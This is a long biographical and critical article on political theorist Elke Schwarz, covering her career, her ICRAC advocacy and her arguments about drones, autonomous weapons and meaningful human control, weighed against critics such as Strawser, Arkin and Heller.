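# Elke Schwarz: career and work on the ethics of drones, autonomous weapons and military AI

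## Education, academic posts and public roles

Elke Schwarz is a political theorist who works on the ethics of military technology. She is Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London and Vice-Chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group that presses governments to regulate robotic weapons. In *Death machines*, her only monograph so far, Schwarz (2018) argued that modern technology has shaped the ethics by which people judge killing in war.

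When Schwarz finished her doctorate in 2013, the public argument was mostly about drones, whose weapons people still fired remotely. Since then she has written about weapons that pick their own targets, artificial intelligence (AI) software that recommends targets to soldiers, and the investors who finance military AI companies. She has also argued for tighter limits, both through ICRAC and in evidence to Parliament. This advocacy is relevant to assessing her scholarship, just as consulting for weapons makers would be relevant to assessing the work of someone who defends these weapons.

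### What the terms cover

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. In this debate, the word usually means an armed one that an operator flies from a distance. Official documents often use longer names, such as "unmanned aerial vehicle" and "remotely piloted aircraft system". Both terms appear in *The UK's Use of Armed Drones* (2018), a report by the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones, a cross-party group of British parliamentarians. "Remotely piloted" is the more helpful label because it makes clear that someone is controlling the aircraft.

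An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the usage of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes respect for the laws of war. The ICRC and ICRAC are separate organisations, but they have been in contact. *Autonomous weapons systems*, an ICRC publication, reports that Kathleen Lawand, then head of the ICRC's arms unit, presented the ICRC's views in an address to ICRAC's annual meeting in London in April 2016.

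The ICRC's full definition is based on two "critical functions": selecting a target, which includes searching for, identifying and tracking it, and attacking it, which includes any use of force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. An aircraft that steers itself to an area and then waits for an order to fire navigates autonomously but falls outside the definition. It would be covered if its software also chose what to hit and fired.

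In *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in April 2023, Schwarz recommended the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. She described autonomy as a spectrum, from simple if-then rules to machine learning systems that adapt to what they sense, and complained that a definition the UK had previously used was too broad and elastic to be much help. A government can hardly restrict a class of weapon that it has not defined. Other written evidence included a warning that a narrow definition would quickly go out of date. The committee still recommended that the government adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, as the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* sets out.

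Military AI is a much wider term that covers any military use of artificial intelligence, including software that proposes targets to people. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, because a human still orders the strike. For much of the past decade, Schwarz has been concerned with whether that person's approval amounts to a real decision.

### Education

Schwarz, a political theorist, took a bachelor's degree in business at Belmont University in the United States, then an MA in Conflict Studies in the War Studies Department of King's College London, and finally a PhD at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE).

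On 15 November 2013, the academic group blog The Disorder Of Things announced in *Dr Schwarz, I Presume?* (2013) that Schwarz, one of its own, had defended her doctoral thesis and passed without corrections. Patrick Hayden and Chris Brown examined her, after a delay that the post attributed to a storm. Her colleagues fairly summarised the thesis as "Arendt, Foucault, and drones". In *The biopolitical condition*, Schwarz (2013) used Hannah Arendt's political thought to criticise the ethical case for technology-driven violence in counter-terrorism.

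### Academic posts

After her PhD, Schwarz was a Teaching Fellow at University College London, Lecturer in International Relations at Anglia Ruskin University and Lecturer in International Politics at the University of Leicester. She then moved to Queen Mary University of London as Lecturer in Political Theory. An older Queen Mary staff profile lists these posts without dates. Her author page on E-IR, a website on international relations, describes her as a lecturer at Leicester and includes articles from December 2015 and October 2017. This suggests she was at Leicester around those years, but the page may be out of date and does not establish when she arrived or left.

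The exact dates of Schwarz's promotions at Queen Mary are unclear. CAPAS, Heidelberg University's Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies, introduced her as a Senior Lecturer when she held a fellowship there in 2022–23. Queen Mary's profile from that academic year, when she was on leave, lists her as a Reader, the rank between senior lecturer and professor, and she used the same title in her House of Lords evidence of April 2023. Heidelberg was probably using a slightly older biography. She was a Reader by April 2023 at the latest, and she became a professor between then and the end of 2024, since the organisers of a 2024 event billed her as Professor.

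Schwarz is Professor of Political Theory in the Department of Sociology, Politics and International Relations at Queen Mary University of London. Older pages place her in the School of Politics and International Relations because the university has since reorganised, not because she changed jobs. The web addresses of the current staff list put the department within a School of Society and Environment.

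She teaches a module called Technology, Politics, War, and Queen Mary lists Nika Mahnic and Nawaf Alessa as her current doctoral students. Besides weapons, she offers supervision on subjects including posthumanism (the study of how technology unsettles the idea of the human) and art and politics. In 2022–23 she was also Director of TheoryLab, part of the School of Politics and International Relations, but her current profile does not list the post.

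During the Heidelberg fellowship, Schwarz was Associate Editor of the journal *New Perspectives* and co-editor of the Springer book series *Frontiers in International Relations*. Queen Mary now says she sits on "several editorial boards" for publications and book series on politics and technology, without naming them. She may well still hold both earlier roles, but neither is confirmed as current.

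Schwarz has had outside funding for her research since 2017, when she began a two-year grant on moral agency and human control of weapons. Her fellowships began in 2022. The most recent, according to Tech Policy Press, is a Global Innovation Fellowship for 2026/27 from the British Academy and the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP).

### ICRAC and the United Nations

Schwarz's most substantial role outside the university is at ICRAC, where she is a Vice-Chair and one of the liaisons to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, according to its members page. ICRAC dates its founding to 2009 and describes itself as a not-for-profit body whose members come from science, technology, law and policy. They want robotics used peacefully and robot weapons regulated. ICRAC helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which seeks international rules on autonomous weapons. The members page lists Peter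 Asaro of The New School in New York as chair. The other vice-chairs include Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University and ICRAC co-founder Jürgen Altmann of the Technical University of Dortmund.

ICRAC does not publish when its members joined, but Schwarz was speaking on its behalf by August 2018. She became Vice-Chair between April 2023, when she described herself only as a member, and September 2025, by which time ICRAC's page listed her in that role.

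The 2018 appearance is the best-documented part of her work at the United Nations. States had been discussing autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. ICRAC (2018) published the statement that Schwarz delivered to the group that August. In it, she welcomed states' move away from loose phrases such as "in-the-loop" and asked them to concentrate on meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep a real understanding of a weapon's use of force and real power over it.

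ICRAC divided meaningful human control into two parts. Control in use covers what the operator must do under humanitarian and human rights law each time force is used. Control by design requires engineers to build the machine so that it cannot operate without meaningful human control. In ICRAC's view, a weapon whose design prevents anyone from sufficiently controlling it would be illegal in itself.

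The statement then set conditions for every attack. A commander or operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to react if it has changed since planning. That person must also think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether hitting it is necessary and appropriate, and who else it might harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Taken literally, these conditions would exclude any weapon sent to search an area and strike whatever matches a description, because nobody could deliberate about a target the machine had not yet found.

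Schwarz was speaking for an organisation, and the published text has no named drafter, so it is better evidence of ICRAC's position than of her own. The distinction matters because she questioned in her own name whether the meaningful human control that ICRAC demanded was possible. Her publication list at Queen Mary includes an essay for the ICRC's law and policy blog, "The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for autonomous weapons systems", dated 29 August 2018, the same day as ICRAC's post.

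### Other organisations and evidence to Parliament

Queen Mary lists more than a dozen bodies with which Schwarz has worked. They include campaign groups and monitors such as Drone Wars UK, Airwars and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, foreign policy and defence institutes such as Chatham House and the Royal United Services Institute, and the ICRC. Queen Mary gives no detail about most of these connections, which could range from long collaborations to single panel appearances. The ICRC connection can be confirmed from *Elke Schwarz*, a contributor page on the ICRC's blog that carries her writing. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has featured her as a speaker. She is also an Associate of the Imperial War Museum and a Fellow of the Royal Society of Arts, a charity concerned with social change that is separate from the Royal Society, the scientific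 academy.

Her older Queen Mary profile also lists the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones. Such groups are informal, made up of members of both Houses, and have none of the powers of a select committee. In the report of its 2018 inquiry, the group thanked thirteen people by name for giving evidence in person, and Schwarz was not among them.

The House of Lords set up a Committee on AI in Weapon Systems in January 2023, and Schwarz sent it written evidence that April. The committee heard from 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023).

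Much of what Schwarz told the peers was about haste. She said states that fear falling behind in an arms race will be tempted to field systems before testing them properly. She thought AI was unusually hard to test, partly because only battle is a fully realistic trial of a weapon. AI software also needs frequent updates to keep working as conditions change, so the version in use may not be the one that was tested. She asked whether any military could test that often, perhaps daily, and whether a commander could understand each new version well enough to answer for what it did.

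Part of the submission is out of date. Schwarz wrote that AI was good only for clearly delineated, narrow tasks in closed environments, and general-purpose models can now do much more than that. This does not show that they would be reliable on a battlefield, however, and the difficulty with testing applies to capable models too. If anything, faster improvement adds to the difficulty because it means more frequent updates.

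She called the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI a good start. But after attending a Royal Air Force workshop on their launch in 2022, she thought they were closer to a list of unsolved problems, and that real operations were unlikely to satisfy many of the five principles. She advised using them as grounds for restricting the spread of military AI, above all in weapons. She held that nobody could at that stage use autonomous weapons in a morally responsible way if the weapons were aimed at people or used in fast-changing battles. She also warned against tying British systems too closely to an ally's, citing the joint work with the United States on Project Convergence as an example.

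The committee reported in December 2023. According to Drone Wars UK, which had submitted its own evidence and had long raised similar concerns, it found that the ministry's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" in its use of AI had "not lived up to reality". Schwarz had argued something close to this in April, but so many other people made submissions that there is little basis for crediting her with the result.

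## From Hannah Arendt to drones: the LSE thesis and Death Machines

In a 2025 podcast interview with Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, Schwarz traced her values to her parents' empathy and integrity. She said her interest in morality and violence came "perhaps" from having witnessed violence.

Schwarz explained why she wrote about drones in a version of a conference paper that she posted in April 2013, some months before her thesis defence. It appeared on her group blog, The Disorder Of Things, as *What We Talked About At ISA*. She was "specifically frustrated" by hearing people describe the drone as a wise and ethical weapon against terrorism. Talk of usefulness and necessity seemed to have taken over the moral discussion, and she kept returning to the question of what ethics is, which she called perhaps foolhardy. Her answer relied on biopolitics,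 an idea she took from two thinkers who meant rather different things by it.

### Biopolitics in Foucault and Arendt

Biopolitics is politics that treats the biological life of populations as something for governments to manage and protect. The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the term famous in the 1970s. He argued that older rulers governed mainly through the threat of death, while modern states also govern by keeping people alive. They count births and deaths, fight epidemics and measure individuals against a norm. In his account, a state devoted to preserving life can justify killing through racism in a broad sense, which marks some people as a danger to the life of everyone else, so that their deaths seem to make the population healthier. An essay on TELOSscope, the blog of the publisher Telos Press, applied this account to American drone strikes.

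Hannah Arendt, the German-born political thinker who fled the Nazis for the United States, never used the word biopolitics. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she separated the labour that keeps people alive from action, in which people who are equal but different speak and begin things together without knowing how they will turn out. Only action counted as politics for her. She thought that modern governments had made the survival and productivity of society their main business, and that administration had displaced politics. Hyvönen, in *From Totalitarian Violence to the Administration of Vital Processes*, traces the reading of Arendt as a theorist of biopolitics back at least to the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who credited her with starting this kind of analysis twenty years before Foucault's *History of Sexuality*. Hyvönen set out to re-evaluate such readings, so Schwarz was building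 on an interpretation that other Arendt scholars dispute.

In her thesis, Schwarz argued that scholars had drawn on Arendt's remarks about life and politics without working them into a systematic theory. She built one in the first half and used it in the second to criticise the moral case for violence in counter-terrorism. The theory describes a process that runs in two directions, both involving *zoe*, the Greek word for the biological life that humans share with animals.

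In one direction, biological life becomes political and technological, as bodies, habits and states of mind become things experts can measure, predict and adjust. In the other, politics shrinks to the management of life, which Schwarz called the "zoeficiation" of politics. People come to see society as an organism and its health as the sole purpose of government. Her blog post gives the example of David Cameron, then prime minister, who described society as "sick" after the London riots of August 2011. Schwarz noted that the cure he had in mind included physical force. Someone who sees rioters as a symptom of disease has little reason to ask whether they have a grievance.

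### How ethics turns into a procedure

If science can measure people and predict what they will do, right conduct starts to look like something experts can work out in advance and write down. In the blog post, Schwarz gave two extreme cases. The biologist E. O. Wilson wanted ethics to become a branch of biology. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was working on an ethics module that would encode moral rules in software so that military robots could kill more humanely than human soldiers do.

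Schwarz contrasted this picture with the view of the philosophers Emmanuel Levinas and Jacques Derrida that an ethical decision arises when one person meets another and does not know the right thing to do. Someone who already knows, as Derrida put it, is only carrying out a program. Schwarz inferred that responsibility depends on the chance of being wrong. In her view, an officer who approves a strike after ticking every box on a checklist has complied with a procedure but has not yet made a moral decision, and can point to the checklist when someone asks who answers for the deaths. She accepted codes of ethics but objected to treating them as all there is to ethics.

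A reader who knew the applied ethics literature replied under the post that Schwarz's picture of the field was "deeply unsubtle and uncharitable". The reader pointed out that many applied ethicists think duties can conflict without any correct resolution. Michael Walzer, a leading figure in just war theory (the tradition of moral reasoning about when and how people may fight wars), has argued that political violence can leave only wrong options. Another commenter thought such writers were dissidents within the discipline. The first reader responded with a survey of philosophers that found no dominant moral theory, and asked Schwarz to cite the authors she had in mind.

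This is a good objection. Wilson was a biologist and Arkin is a roboticist, so their views are weak evidence of what moral philosophers assume. Schwarz's claim is more convincing about governments and armed forces, which do rely on legal reviews and casualty estimates, than about the academic field she was criticising.

### Targeted killing as medicine

Schwarz (2015) applied the theory to targeted killing in *Prescription drones*, published in *Security Dialogue* online in 2015 and in print in 2016. The article examined the medical language that officials used about drones. In spring 2012 John Brennan, then President Obama's chief counter-terrorism adviser, had praised their "surgical precision" in removing the "cancerous tumour called an Al-Qaida terrorist" while limiting damage to the surrounding tissue. Two American officers had already gone further in a 2010 magazine article, "Curing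 Afghanistan", which compared the country to a weakened patient, the insurgents to an infection and military action to antibiotics.

Schwarz thought such medical phrases, usually dismissed as public relations, shaped what officials and the public could see as a moral question. If the state is a physician, a strike is a prescription, and laypeople do not normally vote on prescriptions. She wrote that this language had "adiaphorized" targeted killing. The term is associated with the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman and means moving an act outside moral judgement, so that it seems neither good nor evil. The medical language does this by conflating a technology with a practice. A missile's precision does not determine whether a policy of killing suspects is right.

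Geographical Imaginations' *Losing sight* describes a drone attack on a pickup truck carrying Afghan villagers. A driver named Mohibullah, who had helped load 17 bags of flour onto the truck, reached the burning wreck and could not recognise the bodies of people he had grown up with. The dead included the mother, father, grandmother and little brother of a girl called Aisha.

Suppose that the people who ordered this strike had reasoned in Brennan's terms. They would have started with a diagnosis based on surveillance, which suggested that a militant was in the truck. Next they would have chosen a treatment, perhaps a missile that destroys one vehicle and leaves nearby houses standing. Then they would have estimated the side effects, the number of other passengers who would die, and checked that number against a limit. Better cameras and smaller warheads improve every step. But nobody following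 these steps has to ask who could have challenged the diagnosis, whether the government had any right to kill the suspect, or whether the killing would bring the war closer to its end.

The comparison with surgery also fails because a surgeon operates for the patient's benefit and normally with consent. Aisha's family had not consented to the strike, and any benefit from it went mostly to people far away.

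A defender of targeted killing could fairly reply that military lawyers ask whether a target is lawful, not only whether a strike is precise. Schwarz anticipated something like this in 2013, when she warned that ethics and law were becoming "confused as one". A lawful strike can still be wrong. Still, the medical vocabulary is only one influence on these decisions, as the reply shows. Her argument is about how people justify strikes in public, and showing that the people who approve them think the same way would require evidence from inside the targeting process.

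### What Death Machines added

Much of the thesis was still recognisable in *Death Machines*, which Schwarz published in July 2018. The last chapter before the conclusion is titled "Prescription drones". According to Archambault (2019), in *Book Review*, the biopolitical reading of Arendt fills more than half the book.

The main change from the thesis to the book was in how Schwarz used the theory. The first contribution she claimed in the thesis was an Arendtian account of biopolitics, which she applied to counter-terrorism. In the book she focused on military technology and asked how growing automation and autonomy affect moral thinking. She had already written about Arkin's ethical robots in 2013, but in the book she gave the theme its own chapter, "All hail our robot overlords".

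Drone Wars UK's *Book Review* summarises that chapter's argument. Once people think of themselves as measurable, they also see themselves as improvable and start to compare badly with machines. A drone's sensors do not tire or blink, and software can sort more data than any analyst, so people trust the machine over their own judgement and hand it more of the work. They then adapt to what it can process, until the human being is a component that "must fit into logic of the machine", a phrase Archambault quotes from the book.

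Her main example was the signature strike, an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern the attackers associate with militants. The diagnosis comes from data about movements and contacts. Schwarz added that this kind of risk management has no natural end, because an algorithm that ranks people by risk will always put someone at the top. The example supports part of her case. It shows officials deferring to machines by relying heavily on patterns in data, but people still approved the strikes and fired the missiles.

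Schwarz also argued that the calculations leave some harms out of the moral assessment. Planners can estimate deaths fairly easily, but they have no comparable way to count psychological injury, lost limbs or the damage to social life in a village under circling drones. She called the result "necroethics", an ethics that began with protecting life but ends up mostly counting deaths.

In the same year, she made a related argument to just war theorists in the article "Technology and moral vacuums in just war theorising". She argued that technology sets the limits within which people weigh their choices in war, including whom they may harm, and that theorists often overlook this.

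### How reviewers received the book

Drone Wars UK called *Death Machines* essential reading for anyone working on drones, autonomy and AI, but warned that newcomers to political theory would find it "at times quite dense". The publisher printed praise from Chris Brown, who had examined the thesis, and from Noel Sharkey, then chair of ICRAC. These were sympathetic readers, since Drone Wars UK campaigns on the subject and Schwarz was speaking for ICRAC at the United Nations within weeks of publication.

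Archambault's review in the journal *International Affairs* is more useful as criticism. He found the book "fascinating, stimulating, and at times frustrating". He admired the reading of Arendt and thought it deserved a book to itself, but he felt that it made Schwarz reach violent technologies late and that she then offered few specifics. In his view, she moved between remotely piloted drones, robots working alongside soldiers and fully autonomous weapons that did not yet exist, and said little about how armed forces used any of them.

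Archambault also defended Schwarz's choice to lump these weapons together. Schwarz thinks that weighing the merits of each weapon separately already accepts the way of thinking she rejects, so her approach is at least consistent. But a drone crew can watch a house for hours and call off the attack when a child walks in, while an autonomous weapon may leave nobody able to do so. If both simply express the same biopolitical outlook, the theory gives little reason to regulate one more strictly than the other, and ICRAC's whole programme depends on there being such a reason.

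### Whether a drone can be an ethical weapon

The standard opposing argument comes from "Moral Predators" (2010), by Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Under what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, a commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to deadly danger if a safer method would achieve it as well and as justly. So if a mission is justified and a drone can do it as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander has a duty to send the drone.

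1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) explains that Strawser saw drones as part of a long history of protecting fighters by moving them further from their enemies. Anyone who condemns drones for this distance alone has to explain why other long-range weapons are acceptable.

The Guardian made his position sound cruder by quoting him as saying of drones, "It's all upside. There's no downside". Drone Wars UK's *reflecting on the recent rash of writing on morality and drones* (2012) records the quotation and his later complaint that he had been misrepresented. In his own article for the newspaper, quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*, he said that drones can be morally preferable if they are more discriminate than less precise weapons that put their operators at greater risk. This claim is much harder to refute, partly because it does not commit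 him to defending any actual drone campaign.

Schwarz gave her most direct reply in Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, after a summit on military AI in February 2023. She said that safety for one side does not make the other safer. A government that can strike without risking its own people will use force more readily, she argued, and civilians may then suffer more even if each strike is slightly more precise.

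Strawser and Schwarz are mostly answering different questions. Strawser asks which weapon to use once a mission is justified, while Schwarz asks how owning the weapon affects the number of missions. They could both be right, as in this invented example. Suppose a government with only crewed aircraft would carry out 10 strikes, each killing four civilians, or 40 in total. With drones, it kills only two civilians per strike but orders 30 strikes, so the total rises to 60. If the drones had instead replaced a ground offensive that would have killed hundreds, the comparison would favour them.

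This argument does not require remote killing to be wrong in itself. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, van der Linden (2016) thought that the legal, moral and political problems with drone warfare already made a case for a treaty banning it, though he accepted that the case would be stronger if killing by drone were inherently immoral.

Schwarz told Computer Weekly that more than a decade of drone warfare had clearly indicated that civilian casualties "are not necessarily lessened". The published figures would not support a much stronger claim. *The Great Drone Debate* reports that American counter-terrorism officials put the civilian share of those killed as low as 2.5 per cent, while a Columbia Law School study estimated 35 per cent for 2011. Two former military officers, David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, claimed that 50 civilians were killed for every militant in Pakistan, or about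 98 per cent. Much of this spread probably comes from disagreement about who counts as a militant and whose reports to believe.

Even an agreed percentage would not settle the matter, because it would not show what would have happened without drones. It would help to know how many civilians were killed and injured per operation by drones, crewed aircraft and ground raids against similar targets in similar places. Evidence about the threshold itself would also help, such as records of missions that officials turned down when they had to risk a pilot but approved once they had a drone. Schwarz's reply depends more on such records than on any casualty count, but governments rarely release them.

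In this reply Schwarz argues from the number of deaths, although in *Death Machines* she objected to reducing ethics to such a count. She can do this consistently because she is holding the defenders of drones to their own standard. But if good data showed that drones had saved civilian lives overall, she would lose the argument with Strawser about consequences, though she could still maintain everything she wrote about Arendt.

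## Autonomous weapons and human control: research from 2017 onwards

Schwarz's move from drones to autonomous weapons can be dated to a small grant from the British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust that ran from October 2017 to September 2019. Queen Mary University of London lists the project as "Moral agency and meaningful human control", with a subtitle about exploring military ethical values for the use of autonomous weapons. Moral agency is the capacity to judge right and wrong and to take responsibility to others for one's actions.

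Her best-known publications from these years deal more with the main title than with the subtitle, which suggests a study of what soldiers value. In them, she asks whether a person who works with such a weapon can still act as a moral agent. For evidence about soldiers' attitudes, she cited a master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen at Delft in a 2021 article. Verdiesen found that military personnel in particular perceive autonomous weapons as having a mind of sorts. Schwarz called the thesis influential, but it is weak support for a claim about soldiers in general.

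### Why she doubts meaningful human control

By 2018, meaningful human control was the idea closest to consensus in the United Nations talks. The British group Article 36 had promoted the phrase since 2013, and both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons could accept some version of it. Most versions require much the same conditions as ICRAC's, plus a weapon that behaves predictably. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz argued that AI makes these conditions very hard to meet, however carefully diplomats word them.

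Schwarz started from the view that technologies, besides serving as tools, shape how people think and act. A smartphone connects people as a landline does, but it also changes how often they check their phones and how soon they expect a reply. A system that recommends targets may likewise change what its operator thinks the job is.

Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, published in 2021 in the *Philosophical Journal of Conflict and Violence*, set out the capacities that control requires. She took most of them from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Moral agents must see themselves as answerable to other people, know enough to foresee roughly what their actions will lead to, and decide free of duress and undue influence. Schwarz added that they must recognise when they face a moral question. An officer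 can have full legal authority to fire and still lack any of these capacities.

Deference to machines makes it harder for operators to take responsibility for their decisions. Schwarz drew this point from Noel Sharkey's distinction between slow, deliberative reasoning and the automatic reasoning people use in everyday life. People working with computers mostly reason automatically, fitting fragments into a familiar story without looking for missing evidence. Psychologists call the resulting trust in computer output automation bias. Schwarz accepted that training might help, but thought frequent software updates would stop operators from learning when the system was likely to fail.

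Opacity keeps operators from knowing how a system reaches its results. A neural network finds its own patterns in data, and these may have little to do with what its makers intended. Schwarz's example is a program that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had deliberately chosen training pictures that would produce this mistake, so the example shows that such errors can happen, but not that they are common. An operator who sees only the answer "wolf" cannot tell whether it was based on the animal or the background. Enmity, friendship and culture are even harder to turn into labelled data than the shape of an object, and in war they often matter more.

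When a weapon acts quickly, its operators have no time to use whatever knowledge they still have. Schwarz pointed to Phalanx, a ship-defence gun that detects, assesses and fires within seconds. This is not her best example, because a navy can decide carefully in advance that the gun may shoot down whatever approaches a warship at missile speed. Deciding in advance works much less well for a category such as "militant", because whether a particular person belongs to it depends on facts that nobody can settle beforehand.

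Schwarz wanted to keep meaningful human control, which she considered useful in law as a guarantee of some minimum human involvement. She argued that a military could satisfy the legal test while its operators lost the ability to make moral decisions, and that their moral skills might then deteriorate. This last prediction is the least well supported part of her argument. Confirming it would require studying the same operators over time to see, for example, whether they rejected fewer bad recommendations after a year than in their first month, but her article relied on general research about automation.

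### Approving a machine's recommendation

Project Maven, an American military programme, uses AI to find possible targets in drone footage and other data. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Neil Renic quoted a press report that Maven's users could sign off "as many as 80 targets in an hour", or one every 45 seconds. Renic is an ethicist at the University of New South Wales and, like Schwarz, a member of ICRAC.

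An operator working at this pace might see a recommendation to strike a man in a courtyard, along with his position and a high score. In 2021, Schwarz contrasted this with a recommendation from a commander, whom the operator could ask for reasons and whose training, habits and perhaps prejudices the operator would know something about. The score might come from the man's phone contacts, his route that morning or a mistake in an old database, and the operator cannot find out which in 45 seconds. The last 30 recommendations were fine, as far as anyone could tell. The operator would have to explain refusing this one but could approve it with a click.

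In a hypothetical case, an operator receives 80 recommendations an hour from software that is right nine times out of ten. An operator who approves them all will approve eight mistakes an hour. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the operator can deal with only six targets an hour, and the army loses most of the speed it bought the software for. Even then, the extra time helps only if someone can explain where the software's score came from.

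In *What is...the Role of Automation in War?*, a 2026 podcast by the European International Studies Association, Schwarz described arrangements of this kind, in which a person still orders the strike, as "quasi-autonomous". The term seems fair for the operator in the example. But rushed approvals do not show that human control is impossible, since a military could cap the number of approvals per hour or require a second analyst. Such measures would slow strikes or require more staff, and armed forces competing on speed will be reluctant to adopt them.

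If the man in the courtyard turns out to be a shopkeeper, investigators can at least question the operator. With a fully autonomous weapon, the commander may have had no way to foresee the attack, the programmers never chose this target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. The worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm done by an autonomous system is called the responsibility gap, and is closely associated with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Some lawyers disagree, including Bo (2025), who disputed in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that such gaps will always exist, whether or not AI caused the mistake. Schwarz's concern would remain even if a court always found someone to convict, because she wants a person to take responsibility before the killing.

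### Killing without hatred

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz had already widened the argument from the single operator to the whole organisation. They accepted that machines do not feel the rage, fear and hatred that lead soldiers to commit atrocities, as defenders of autonomous weapons often point out, but replied that some of the worst killing in history was done calmly. They quoted the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who wrote that "cold violence" should disturb people far more than "the beast of rage in man".

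Their concern was "intensified systematization", in which classifying people, calculating and optimising for their elimination take priority over everything else. They argued that autonomous weapons always kill in this way. They did not object to organisation as such. Armies depend on it, and the laws of war are themselves a system of rules.

They draw historical comparisons with colonial war, ethnic cleansing and genocide. During the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot. They measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and removed women and children and anything else that might sustain the guerrillas. Once the army treated a whole population as support for the enemy, individuals could not show that they were innocent.

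The article opens with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a minor part in the Hiroshima bombing and later suffered immense guilt. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote to him that people could now serve "like screws in a machine" in acts whose effects they could not imagine. Renic and Schwarz use Eatherly's case to discuss the people who do the killing, because they think systematic violence dehumanises them too.

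In the EISA podcast, Schwarz summarised how this happens. Authorisation lets people hand the decision to someone, or something, that seems to know better. Routine makes each person's contribution one small step in a process. Dehumanisation then turns the target into an entry in a category. The operator in the earlier example experiences all three without hating anyone. The operator treats the software as the authority, gives approval with one click among many, and sees the man in the courtyard as a score.

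The history supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. People ordered these campaigns for political reasons, often with a good deal of racism, and Kitchener would still have wanted to cut off the guerrillas even if his army had been badly organised. The cases also all ended in terrible harm, so a fairer test would include disciplined forces that killed fewer people because they followed strict procedures.

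A narrower version of the argument is harder to rebut. Mass killing usually needs many participants, some of whom hesitate, refuse or talk about it afterwards. A government that can use machines needs far fewer people to cooperate. This would matter even if most soldiers obeyed most of the time.

### Arkin and Heller on real soldiers

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose ethics software Schwarz had criticised in 2013, held that military robots only had to break the laws of war less often than people do. He argued that a soldier who may die in the next second has a strong reason to shoot at an unclear shape, and one who has just lost a friend may want revenge. Robots, in his view, have no lives to protect, so they can hold fire until they are more certain. They can also work, in words that Renic and Schwarz quoted, "without emotions that cloud their judgment".

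Renic and Schwarz called this kind of argument compelling but speculative. Their account of cold violence covers atrocities that Arkin's leaves out, such as those of the Boer War, but it does not refute him on the cases he had in mind. A robot that did not panic at a checkpoint could still save a family in an approaching car. However, the robot's restraint depends on its owner, who can loosen the settings for every machine at once with a software update. A government cannot remove soldiers' consciences that way, although they are unreliable.

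Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argued in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that opponents of these weapons compare machines with an ideal person who perceives accurately, reasons well, is untroubled by anger or fear and reliably acts on his decisions. He used decades of psychological research on bias, exhaustion and stress to show that real soldiers are nothing like this. He thought machines would eventually obey the laws of war better than people.

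Heller responded to the claim that only humans may decide to kill by arguing that an autonomous weapon decides nothing. It carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so a person has already decided. He also thought the law required less human understanding than critics assumed. He argued that recognising surrender, for example, is close to recognising an object, because a soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag. He accepted that other cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns, need human judgement.

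Heller and Schwarz agree more than their rhetoric suggests, since both doubt that a person supervising a fast machine adds much protection. Schwarz concludes that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons. Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which relies mainly on people approving the weapon beforehand. Schwarz's point to the House of Lords about constant updates is a good reply, because a certificate for one version of the software is of little use for the next.

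Heller also conceded that the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons is that replacing soldiers with machines puts fewer soldiers at risk and so makes it easier for democracies to start wars. He added, however, that this argument applies to most weapons of the past century. Schwarz had used much the same argument against drones.

### Who had the better of the exchange

In their reply, Schwarz and Renic made little use of this concession. They argued instead that critics need not believe soldiers are good. In their view, the laws of war were made by and for flawed people who still understand what it means to kill, and choosing a category of target in advance is not the same as deciding to kill a particular person.

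Their strongest criticism was of Heller's evidence. Part of his case for machine vision rested on company material, including a 94.78 per cent accuracy figure from Malong Technologies. Another, of nearly 95 per cent, came from a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much of a guide to how a weapon would perform in a ruined city against people trying to fool it.

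Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepted that they were right to distrust industry claims. He restated his test so that, for each kind of combat, a state could use an autonomous weapon only if it had shown that the weapon complied with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. That might happen soon at sea or in the air, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. This position is much more careful than the one in his 2023 abstract.

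He then asked whether Schwarz and Renic would still object if the machines did better in the comparison. If so, they would have to accept that their position could lead to civilian deaths. If not, their objection rested only on a prediction that machines would do badly, and not on principle.

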